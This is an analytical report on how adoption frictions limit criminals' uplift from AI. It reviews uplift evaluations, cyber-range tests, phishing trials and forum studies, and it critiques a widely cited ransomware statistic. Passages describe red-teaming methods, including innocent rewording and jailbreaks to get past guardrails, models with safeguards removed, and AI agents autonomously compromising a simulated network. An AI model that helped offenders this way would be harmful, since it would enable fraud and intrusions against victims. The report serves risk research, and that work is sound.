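# How adoption frictions limit the criminal uplift from AI

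## Capability uplift and criminal use

AI developers and government institutes test AI models to measure how much they add to what offenders can already do. They use the results to help decide who may use a model and under what safeguards. Whether offenders adopt the model is a separate question, and its answer can be very different.

Phishing, the sending of messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money, shows the gap between AI capability and criminal use. Several research teams have shown that language models write effective phishing emails, and OpenAI released a capable model to the public in November 2022. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that the FBI saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. Complaints then fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 193,000 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025, according to Strozniak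 (2026) in *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*. Online crime as a whole was growing, with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), recording losses of $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before.

Complaint counts measure phishing only roughly. People report a phishing message when they notice it, so better-written messages could lower the count while doing more damage, and a victim who loses a lot of money may file the complaint under another category. Still, if a tool made phishing emails almost effortless to produce, one would expect some change in phishing complaints, the FBI's largest category, but three years of totals show no obvious one.

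### Uplift, adoption and misuse

*Uplift* is how much better a person can do something with an AI system than with the other tools available to them. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express uplift as how well people do a task with AI divided by how well they do it without. A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a separate warning sign. An *uplift evaluation* measures uplift on a harmful task or a harmless stand-in for one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes the institute's evaluations as formal measurements of a model's ability to "uplift criminal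 activity".

*Adoption* is an offender's regular use of a tool in committing crimes. Someone who asks a chatbot for a scam script once, or boasts on a forum about having done so, has not adopted it. An *adoption friction* is anything that delays or prevents adoption of a tool that would work. For example, offenders may already have a method that pays, distrust the new tool's output, or fear that using it will help the police find them. The definition covers only tools that would work because a tool that fails at the task provides no uplift for a friction to limit.

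*Observed misuse* is criminal use of AI that investigators, developers, victims or researchers have detected. The FBI's first figures on it, for 2025, show 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses that year. The true share could be much higher, since many victims cannot tell whether a machine wrote to them. It could also be lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that incident reports rarely allow confident attribution, because a trend that looks AI-driven may have an unrelated cause.

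A *threat model* describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, how often and with what damage. Developers commonly write them for biological weapons and cyberattacks. An uplift result is one input to a threat model, but people often treat it as the whole model.

### From capability to harm

A capable model does no criminal harm until somebody gets access to it, decides that it beats their current way of working, and uses it in a real attempt. The attempt then has to get through every step of the crime and past the victim's defences, and the victim has to lose something. Risk analysts compress this chain into four quantities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, who modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, combine the number of offenders, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and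 the loss from each success. Multiplied together, they give the expected harm per year:

*H* = *N* × *k* × *p* × *L*

where *N* is the number of offenders, *k* the attempts each, *p* the chance of success and *L* the loss per success.

An intrusion into a company's network has several steps, and the offender must complete all of them. The chance of success, *p*, is therefore the chance of completing the first step, times the chance of completing the second given that the first worked, and so on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models cyberattacks this way. So AI can make one step almost certain to succeed and still leave *p* low if another step usually fails.

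Offenders who adopt an AI tool will have different values from those who do not, so the harm splits into two parts. With the subscript 1 for adopters and 0 for everybody else:

*H* = *N*₁*k*₁*p*₁*L*₁ + *N*₀*k*₀*p*₀*L*₀

To see what the tool adds, write *h* for the harm that a single offender does in a year, which is *k* × *p* × *L*. Suppose that *S* existing offenders switch to the tool and that *M* newcomers take up crime because of it. The added harm is

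Δ*H* = *S* × (*h*₁ − *h*₀) + *M* × *h*₁

If nobody adopts, *S* and *M* are both zero, so the added harm is zero however large *h*₁ is. The formula assumes that those who switch are typical offenders, which may not be true. If skilled offenders switch first, they will already have been doing more damage than average, and in a simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters, some of the effect of their skill would look like an effect of the AI.

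Murray and colleagues avoid the split by defining the added risk as what AI contributes when every offender in the scenario fully uses it, with complete access to the model's dangerous abilities. In the notation above, every existing offender switches. This is a sensible way to find an upper limit on the harm, but that limit can be far from a forecast of next year's crime.

Uplift evaluations mainly provide evidence about *p*, and often about only one or two of the steps within it. Tests of what a model can do alone, with no human comparison group, also provide evidence about *p*. Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps to complete. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and no model from before 2026 completed all 32. Two models released in April 2026 completed the attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of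 10 runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 according to a report that month and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. Anterola and colleagues put the probability of success at about 0.2 for GPT-5.5 and, using the later evaluation, 0.6 for Mythos Preview, but they caution that the simulation does not directly estimate how often real criminals would succeed.

A test that times people can also put an upper limit on *k*, since it shows how many attempts would fit into a week. An offender may make fewer, because somebody who saves an hour a day may stop work an hour early instead of spending it on more victims. The number of adopters depends entirely on offenders' choices, and the loss per success depends partly on them, because offenders pick their targets.

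These are also the quantities on which experts disagree most. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate AI's effect on one kind of ransomware attack, in which the attacker locks or steals a company's data and demands payment. Their estimates of the number of offenders, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their estimates of the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed one and the number of offenders has no such limit.

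### Types of offender

Developers' safety policies tend to describe offenders loosely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed the policies of twelve companies and found undefined labels such as "well-resourced", and some policies that described no offender at all. The research organisation RAND has a more exact scale for assessing who might steal a model's files, with five tiers from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The second tier covers one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks and up to $10,000.

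For adoption, what an offender wants and fears matters as much as what they can afford, and five types need separate treatment.

*Novices* have little skill and few working methods to give up, so they should be keen to adopt AI, but they cannot tell when it has got something wrong. In January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, predicted that by 2025 novices would gain more from AI in phishing and other deception than any other offenders, though from a low base. It predicted that they would gain nothing in moving through a network once inside it.

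Skilled freelancers, who write malicious software or break into networks for hire, can check what a model produces. They also already have tools that work, and their customers will go elsewhere if a job goes badly.

*Organised groups* such as ransomware gangs can pay someone to adapt a new tool to their business, but they already have routines that make money and a lot to lose if a tool exposes them. The NCSC expected AI to help them with deception and with getting stolen data out, but only minimally with malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

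State-backed teams have money, in-house experts and little fear of arrest at home. The NCSC judged the most capable of them best placed to use AI in advanced operations. Their main worry is probably secrecy, since the developer of a commercial model can see what users type.

*Lone attackers bent on mass killing* fit the equation badly. There are very few of them, and one success could cause enormous loss. Each may make a single attempt and needs a tool to work only once, so "regular use" hardly applies. Many years without an attack are also weak evidence about the next year. When the policies that Zhang collected describe people who might build biological or chemical weapons, they mostly describe their skill, education or resources. Anthropic's, for example, refers to individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree.

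Zhang proposes replacing the loose labels with six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would help anyone designing a test. But all six describe an offender's means, so even with a fully accurate profile, a developer could not tell whether that person would bother to change tools.

### Cybercrime-as-a-service

Few offenders outside the state-backed teams invent anything. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the hackers of the 1980s and early 1990s as a small, fairly skilled population who built their own tools. Later some began to sell tools, which were hard to use, and a side trade grew in helping buyers set them up. Sellers then found it more profitable to rent out the tools and the help together, a model called *cybercrime-as-a-service*. One group now specialises in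 breaking into networks and sells the access, another rents out botnets (collections of hijacked computers), and the customer needs little skill. LabHost, which police disrupted in April 2024, was one of the world's largest such services for phishing, according to Europol's *Organised crime online*. Hughes and colleagues find that new classes of software flaw come from universities, security companies and governments, and rarely if ever from this underground. Criminals show their ingenuity in adapting the flaws and running the business.

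The division of labour shows up in what offenders post about. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, sorted nine fraud communities on the darknet forum Dread into six stages of a fraud, from technical preparation to laundering the money. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted in only one stage. The 8.8% that posted in three or more stages wrote 48.4% of the content. This pattern is what a trade of specialists would produce, though an account may not correspond to one person, and posting about a stage doesn't prove that someone works in it.

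When criminals rent their tools, AI adoption depends mostly on the supplier. If a phishing service builds a language model into its kit, all of its customers adopt AI at once, perhaps without noticing. If the service's operators see no profit in doing so, their customers' enthusiasm matters little. The number of adopters can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then jump. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around models' guardrails (the training, filters and account monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests) and sell the resulting tools as a service to novices.

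### A lasting limit or a delay

One reading of the phishing figures is that frictions are a lasting limit and a better model would change little, because offenders have good reasons to stay with what they know and AI speeds up steps that were never holding them back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found some support for this in attack counts from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit body. The counts rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group put down to the closure of Freenom, a supplier of free web addresses. If losing free addresses cut phishing that sharply, then writing the emails was probably not the *bottleneck*, the step that limits how much crime is completed however fast the other steps become.

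Frictions may instead only delay criminal uplift. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allowed that adoption might be gradual, with the increase still to come. Hughes and colleagues searched a very large archive of underground forums and chat channels and found little disruption from AI outside trades that were already heavily automated, such as social media bots and the manipulation of search results. They also argue that innovations in cybercrime generally take a long time to mature. If so, we would expect little disruption in the first few years whether frictions are a lasting limit or only a delay.

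Evidence from 2026 suggests that adoption frictions delay criminal uplift rather than prevent it, at least for some crimes. In April, Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) described criminals using AI to lower the barrier to entry and scale up their operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found many incidents of criminal misuse, and rapid growth in their number, in records up to the end of August. Those records come from the OECD's AI incident monitor, which draws on news coverage, so some of the growth may reflect increased press attention. In October, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported a former White House cyber chief's warning that autonomous attacks had already arrived. In May 2025, the NCSC had thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The 84% figure may overstate uplift, because an attack linked to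 AI may be one that the same gang would have carried out without it.

If adoption frictions last, a model can do well on an uplift evaluation for years without much consequence, and the evaluation overstates the danger. If frictions only delay criminal use, the same result is an early warning, and developers and governments need to know how long the delay will be. How long frictions last may differ between crimes, and even between steps of the same crime. In late 2026, TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reported that hackers were launching so many AI-based attacks that they had no time to collect the ransoms. Those hackers had overcome whatever had kept them from adopting AI, but were then limited by their own working hours.

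## What uplift tests measure and find

Researchers test for criminal uplift in three main ways. They can give a model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers automatically. They can have an *agent*, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, run a simulated operation from start to finish. Or they can run a trial that compares results with and without AI. Only a trial measures uplift directly, because uplift is the difference between those results. With the other two methods, someone still has to judge how much of the model's work an offender could have done without it.

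### Automated task suites

In a task suite, every model gets the same tasks and is marked the same way, usually by a program or another model, so the test is easy to repeat when a new model comes out. The suite doesn't measure what an offender would choose to ask, what they would do with the answers, or whether a victim would be deceived.

Models also quickly become too capable for test suites to measure their progress. OpenAI reported a score of 100% for its GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so that benchmark cannot show whether the next model is better. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test report by the security firm Irregular, found that the model averaged 100% on short network-attack tasks, against 94% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, against 85%. But the newer model was hardly any better at evasion, a skill that matters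 a lot to anyone afraid of getting caught, scoring 52% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud test suite from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers worked with police and policy experts on three scenarios. In the romance scam, the offender uses a false identity on a dating site, builds trust over time and then asks for money. In the CEO impersonation, the offender poses as an executive to get an employee to transfer funds or share sensitive information. In the identity theft, the offender obtains someone's personal data and uses it to impersonate them, for instance to take over an account. Each scenario had three versions: one for a lone offender with little technical skill, one for a lone offender with programming or security knowledge, and one for an organised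 group.

Mai and colleagues divided each crime into six stages: planning, gathering information on the target, faking identities or documents, contacting and deceiving the target, avoiding detection, and scaling up. They asked the model an opening question and a follow-up at each stage, making twelve questions in all. They wrote every sequence twice, once stating the criminal purpose openly and once wording the same requests as if for a legitimate purpose. They also tried adding *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to answer requests its guardrails should refuse.

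The researchers put the questions to 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI, all from 2025 or earlier. Two were versions of *open-weight models* (models anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring their use) that had been retrained to remove their guardrails. The researchers ran each of the 20,088 evaluations five times.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. *Actionability* is whether the answer contains material an offender could use. A refusal scores 1, generic information 2, a draft that needs more work 3, something ready to use 4, and tools that carry out tasks themselves 5 or 6. *Information access* is whether the model gathered information better than a basic web search would. On actionability, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts somewhat less than the experts agreed with one another (0.72 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).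 On information access, it agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with one another.

Most of the answers would have been little use to a criminal. On actionability, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information access, the figures were 67.5% and 7.5%. The models without guardrails were more helpful, with 22.5% of their answers ready to use or better. Innocent wording raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access, while the added jailbreaks had no detectable effect. CEO impersonation drew the most help and identity theft the least. The type of offender supposedly asking made almost no difference.

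These scores measure a model's willingness to help at least as much as its ability. When prompts were worded innocently, a small Llama model without guardrails had the highest predicted actionability score, 3.26, and the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.45. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that safety training, not capability, determines the risk. But offenders can choose their model, so the average across all 14 matters less than the score of the best one they can get. In this study, that was the small Llama model, whose drafts on average needed more work. Mai and colleagues did not test a leading model with its guardrails removed, which might have been much more useful to an offender.

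The study also covers only text, although much of the reported AI fraud involves synthetic images and video. The questions were fixed, whereas a real offender who got a useless answer could have rephrased the question. Mai and colleagues also did not measure the AI's answers against web search. Experts judged from experience what a search would have found, so "limited uplift" is partly their estimate.

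### Simulated operations

To simulate an operation, testers build a target, give an agent a goal and see how far it gets without human help. They set the network, the starting access and the tools in advance. They usually leave out the staff who use the network, the defenders who notice an intruder, and the offender who would have to choose this victim over another.

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest *cyber range* (a simulated network for testing attacks). In April, Claude Mythos Preview had completed an easier range, which was small and weakly defended and included a way in planted by the institute. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, and it imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months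 designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. Constantin gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

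At those prices, cost would stop very few people. The second-lowest tier of attacker on RAND's scale has up to $10,000, enough for almost 60 typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. A lack of skill might not stop them either, since both Astra models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools, something the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

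The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, however, so the result measures only ability, unlike the fraud study, which measured a mixture of ability and willingness. The result does not show what a member of the public could get the models to do. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and kept a more permissive version for security specialists it had approved.

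A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details but started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The runs are therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside. Specialists already sell such footholds, so this limitation matters less for crime.

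The lack of active defenders matters more. Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody watching for intruders and responding, so the test cannot show whether the models would have stayed hidden, kept their access or done real damage. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate. As Thesis9 notes, the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing one range does not show the most a model can do. That is fair for capability, but given the missing defenders and the head start, 12 out of 12 could easily overstate the success rate of real criminals.

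### Trials with people

Trials take two forms. In one, researchers give some participants an AI system and set everybody the same task, as they have done with novices in biology laboratories. In the other, they send people messages, some written by AI and some by humans, and count how many people fall for them. Both hold the task and setting constant, and random assignment makes it likely that any difference in results comes from the AI. The trials don't cover what comes before or after the task.

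*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far to compare personalised phishing by AI and by humans. The trial targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's regular security training. Open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware used search results about each person to write a short profile, then used the profile to write an email. A senior phishing researcher wrote personalised emails to 100 randomly chosen employees, with five minutes to research each target and two minutes to write each email. Other staff received one of two generic emails, one written by a human and the other by AI.

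| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of those delivered, like the other rates, it would be 10.4%.)

Whether this counts as uplift depends on what the offender would otherwise have done. The AI emails had less than half the click rate of emails an expert wrote by hand. But the expert took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, which produced about two clicks per hour of work. The models took about 45 seconds per email on a single processor, which produced about eight clicks an hour with hardly any human effort. Czybik and colleagues estimated the cost at about three cents per email. In the harm equation, *p* fell, but *k* rose by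 more. Emails personalised by AI had nearly three times the click rate of generic phishing, which is what most recipients see.

Some of that tripling probably comes from differences between the employees who received each type of email. Only employees with public information online could get a personalised email, while most generic emails went to employees without such information. Among employees with public information, generic emails had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the group, so personalisation itself may have come closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it.

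Other features of the trial could have lowered or raised the click rates. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which would lower the rates, and Czybik and colleagues avoided the more capable commercial models for the sake of privacy and realism. But the university had also put the sending server on its spam filter's list of approved senders. The filter might not have made much difference, since it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. The link in the emails led to a training page, so the trial did not measure how many people would have typed in a password, or how often a second login check would have made the password useless.

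In smaller trials, AI has matched or outperformed humans. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested 101 people and found that 54% clicked on emails from a fully automated system, the same share as for human experts, compared with 12% for a control email. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied how romance scams gradually build trust. For a week, 22 participants chatted with a person and an AI agent, believing both were human. They trusted the agent more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. The exact percentages are unreliable with so few participants, and a professional scammer might have done better than the human in the trial.

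Gressel and colleagues' result differs from that of the fraud study, in which models offered little practical help with romance scams, because the two studies tested different uses of the models. Mai and colleagues asked models for plans and materials, which guardrails often block. Gressel and colleagues had the model hold the conversation itself, and a friendly chat contains little that would trigger a guardrail. A model can therefore do badly on one test of romance fraud and very well on another, and an offender only needs to find the use that works.

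### What an offender has to supply

In all of these tests, the researchers had already decided that the offender would attempt the crime. Mai and colleagues' script put all twelve questions to a model regardless of its replies, and the agents in Zero Energy had orders to attack. The tests therefore don't measure whether a fraudster whose scam already makes money would want to change it.

A script also keeps asking however many times the model refuses, and an agent will work on a network for 42 hours if someone pays for it. Many offenders would give up much sooner, although a persistent one could do better than a fixed script by changing the questions.

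Uplift tests also leave out the fear of arrest. The university's administration and staff council had approved the phishing trial, and no police force would have investigated an attack on Zero Energy. For an offender, every attempt can leave evidence, so a tool that works every time may still be a bad choice if it makes prison more likely.

These tests also did not require anyone to turn success into money. Czybik and colleagues measured nothing after the click, the cyber range test ended once the network was compromised, and none of the six stages in the fraud study covers laundering the proceeds. An offender who gets that far still needs someone to buy the data or pay the ransom, and a way to collect the money without being traced by the police.

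## How criminal use of AI is observed

Uplift tests show what AI could do for an offender, but it is harder to find out what offenders actually do with it because most of them hide their activity. Researchers read offenders' forum posts, AI developers review accounts, security companies question victims, and police count complaints. The results can look very inconsistent. For example, in October 2026 a security company linked AI to 84% of ransomware attacks, while the FBI had linked it to about 2% of the complaints it received in 2025.

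Much of the confusion comes from mixing up whether offenders mention AI, whether they use it, and whether it changes how much harm they do. People can talk about AI for months without using it. A gang that has a chatbot translate its ransom notes has used AI, but the chatbot adds no harm if the gang would have collected the same money without it. Evidence of regular use helps estimate the number of adopters (*S* and *M* in the harm equation), but not how much more damage AI lets each of them do, which is much harder to observe.

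### Two studies of underground forums

The larger forum study, by Hughes and colleagues, used CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They collected in full every thread that contained any of thirteen terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". This produced 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. The
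 count includes threads that aren't about AI, because words like "model" and "prompt" also appear in many other conversations.

The researchers used software to group the threads by similarity into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. They never found more than 100 threads a month in those 11 topics. But when they checked the software against six forum boards devoted to AI, it had failed to place 43.7% of the threads in any topic.

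The main findings therefore rest on manual reading. Two researchers read 3,203 threads, of which 300 came from a random sample, 300 from a sample spread across the topics, and 2,603 from a language model prompted to find discussions of coding or hacking with AI. One of them then read more than 20,000 further discussions. About 80% of the threads the model picked were relevant, but they were mostly long conversations about AI coding and would have been badly misleading on their own. The random threads showed other, far more common uses of AI that the model had not been prompted to find.

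Hughes and colleagues found much interest in AI but patchy adoption. Many of the success stories about AI coding came from people describing their day jobs or hobbies. The researchers' message to industry was "don't panic yet", according to *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh's public summary of the study.

That headline was soon out of date, at least as a description of use. Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. They found that forum members took up Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers from January 2026, just as programmers in ordinary companies were doing. It is much less clear that this made them better criminals. People in the 2026 threads often announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make any money from it.

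*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) draws on far fewer conversations, but from a different part of the underground. Its data came from Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums and employs one of the three researchers. Flare's AI search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025 for the question "How are AI and its malicious uses discussed?" After reviewing a summary of each, the researchers kept 163 threads, containing 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors on 21 forums, which they coded and analyzed by hand.

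Dupont and colleagues interpreted the threads using the sociologist Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which people hear about an innovation, form an opinion of it, decide whether to adopt it, start using it, and finally confirm or reverse their decision. A small group of innovators, nominally the first 2.5% of the population, goes through these stages first. Dupont and colleagues judged that criminal use of AI in the first half of 2025 was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity". A small core of innovators had some expertise, while others were still arguing about which tools to use and what to use them for. Doubts and worries about AI were the focus of 17.6% of the conversations.

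The judgement depends partly on what they left out. They excluded threads about using AI to make pornography or non-consensual sexual images, because these came mainly from low-level hacking forums and seemed peripheral to their question. They also excluded long lists of free AI tools and supposed AI systems for making money from cryptocurrency, which looked like attempts to cheat other criminals. These exclusions are defensible in a study of hacking and fraud, but Hughes and colleagues found a seller offering AI-made nude images of women as early as spring 2023, so people were already trying to make money from at least one of the excluded uses. The exclusions also mean that 163 out of 12,707 is not an adoption rate.

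Still, the two studies broadly agree, even though they used different archives and methods and Dupont and colleagues covered forums that are much harder to join. Of their 163 threads, 73 came from XSS and Exploit.in, which admit people only by invitation or after vetting. If only beginners were sceptical about AI, there would probably be less scepticism on those two forums.

### What forums leave out

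Neither study covers the most private groups. CrimeBB's forums are open to anyone, and even on vetted forums strangers talk to each other. A ransomware gang that has built AI into its operation can discuss it in its own chat channels. Many offenders may also have left forums for other platforms. In November 2025, Flare was collecting messages from more than 87,000 cybercrime channels on the messaging app Telegram, as well as from 170 forums, but all the threads that Dupont and colleagues kept were from forums.

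Some of the people posting aren't offenders. Dupont and colleagues point out that police and security companies place analysts on the forums, and that these analysts have to post regularly to be believed. Nobody knows how many of the 2,264 messages the analysts wrote. Forum members also now use chatbots to write posts that build their reputations, which inflates the amount of talk. On the other hand, Flare's search tool may have undercounted by missing threads written in slang, particularly in languages other than English.

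The most serious problem with forum evidence is probably that criminals who find a profitable new method have good reason not to explain it where competitors and police can read it. Forums could then fill up with complaints from people for whom AI didn't work.

Hughes and colleagues argue that real gains from AI would leave traces, even though some offenders may keep their discoveries to themselves. Anyone who could show a working method would gain status. If AI tools made offenders much more productive, others would also pay for access, adaptations, guides and help, and sellers would advertise these. The researchers found no such market for using AI in the routine work of cybercrime, such as setting up servers, managing botnets or cashing out.

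Sellers have appeared quite openly where forum members wanted something from AI that they couldn't easily get. Hughes and colleagues found people reselling accounts on the main chatbots, and one seller of nude images published a price list starting at a dollar a picture. A trade in helping buyers set up hacking tools grew up in the same way before cybercrime-as-a-service existed.

A tool that works without adaptation doesn't need a secondary market. Some forum members asked for bots that could pass as human while browsing online marketplaces. Others generally told them to use the mainstream companies' own agents, which could already do much of the job, and no market developed. In that case, the lack of a market was a sign that the tool was easy to get. As general-purpose agents improve, this will probably happen more often, and looking for a secondary market will become a less informative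 test.

The amount of discussion is just as hard to interpret. Threads about using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then steadily declined. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because people compared notes until the methods worked and then had less to discuss. Talk about criminal AI tools has also declined since early 2024, which they interpret as disappointment. Both interpretations are plausible because the researchers had read the threads, but nobody could have told success from failure by the counts alone.

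There were also more signs of a market on the vetted forums. Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI products mentioned across 50 threads, though 21 came up only once or twice. On Exploit.in, one seller advertised an AI system, customised for each buyer's operation, that would phone victims and talk like a real person. Hughes and colleagues, looking mostly at lower-level forums, had found no real discussion of successful voice fraud against businesses. The advertisement doesn't prove that anyone bought the product or that it worked, but it suggests that a market can exist where researchers studying open forums would not see it.

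The secondary-market argument works best for ordinary forum members who need adapted tools, and it makes a large hidden transformation among them unlikely up to July 2026. It provides little evidence about professional gangs, who can hire their own developers. It also can't support conclusions about the rise in AI-run intrusions reported from September 2026, because the data ended before then.

### Developers, security companies and police

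AI developers can observe criminal use most directly because they can examine what people type into their products. They publish reports on some of the offenders they catch. But they cannot detect offenders who run open-weight models on their own computers or whose requests look innocent, so the people in these reports are likely to be the less careful ones. Developers also seldom learn what happened to the victim, so they can document an attempt in detail without knowing whether it caused any loss.

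AI developers have mixed incentives when they report misuse. A developer may want to show that it is vigilant, and reporting a dangerous attack also promotes its model as capable, but too many such reports would suggest weak safeguards. Outsiders usually can't check the reports because, as Hughes and colleagues note, the companies generally don't release the underlying data. They cite Anthropic's November 2025 report on an AI-assisted espionage campaign. Critics responded that the attackers seemed to have failed often and doubted that AI had made much difference. Dupont and colleagues consider the same report a thorough analysis and point out that Anthropic itself described how the model's false statements had hindered the attackers.

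Security companies investigate break-ins for their customers and survey thousands of others. They can see what an intruder did to a network and often how the intruder got in, but they usually can't see the intruder's own screen. If a well-written email tricked an employee into giving away a password, the email alone won't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. These companies also sell protection against the threat they measure. Dupont and colleagues describe the industry's long-standing habit of marketing through "fear, uncertainty and doubt", and Hughes and colleagues warn of an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

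Police and complaint statistics come closest to measuring harm, because victims report what they lost. They are a poor guide to AI use, because victims often don't recognise it. Police can establish AI use much more firmly when they seize an offender's computer, but they do this in few cases and often years after the crime.

Complaint figures probably understate the use of AI and vendors' figures probably overstate it, but nobody knows by how much, so averaging them wouldn't give a reliable estimate.

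### The "80%" and "84%" figures

The most notorious figure comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, which reported that 80.83% of ransomware attacks came from offenders who used AI (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025). The paper's subtitle restated this as "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Two of the four researchers worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

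Siegel and colleagues listed the gangs they considered AI users and counted every attack by those gangs as AI-driven, whether or not AI had played any part in it. Their count therefore doesn't measure how many attacks used AI. The evidence that the gangs used AI was also thin. For Akira, which carried out 314 attacks in 2024, they cited a web page headed with a warning that the gang was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025".

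The arithmetic is worse. The figure is 2,272 attacks out of a "total" of 2,811. A table later in the paper lists the attacks by ten gangs, and their attacks for 2024 add up to exactly 2,811:

815 + 340 + 548 + 314 + 155 + 189 + 199 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,811

The total therefore covers only ten ransomware gangs. Eight of them account for the 2,272 attacks counted as AI-enabled. The other two, Play and Medusa, carried out the remaining 539, which Siegel and colleagues did not count as AI-enabled. Yet their table lists all ten gangs under a heading that calls them the top ten "AI Associated" ransomware groups. Counting all ten as AI users would have given a figure of 100%. Excluding LockBit, which carried out 815 attacks, along with Play and Medusa would have given 52%.

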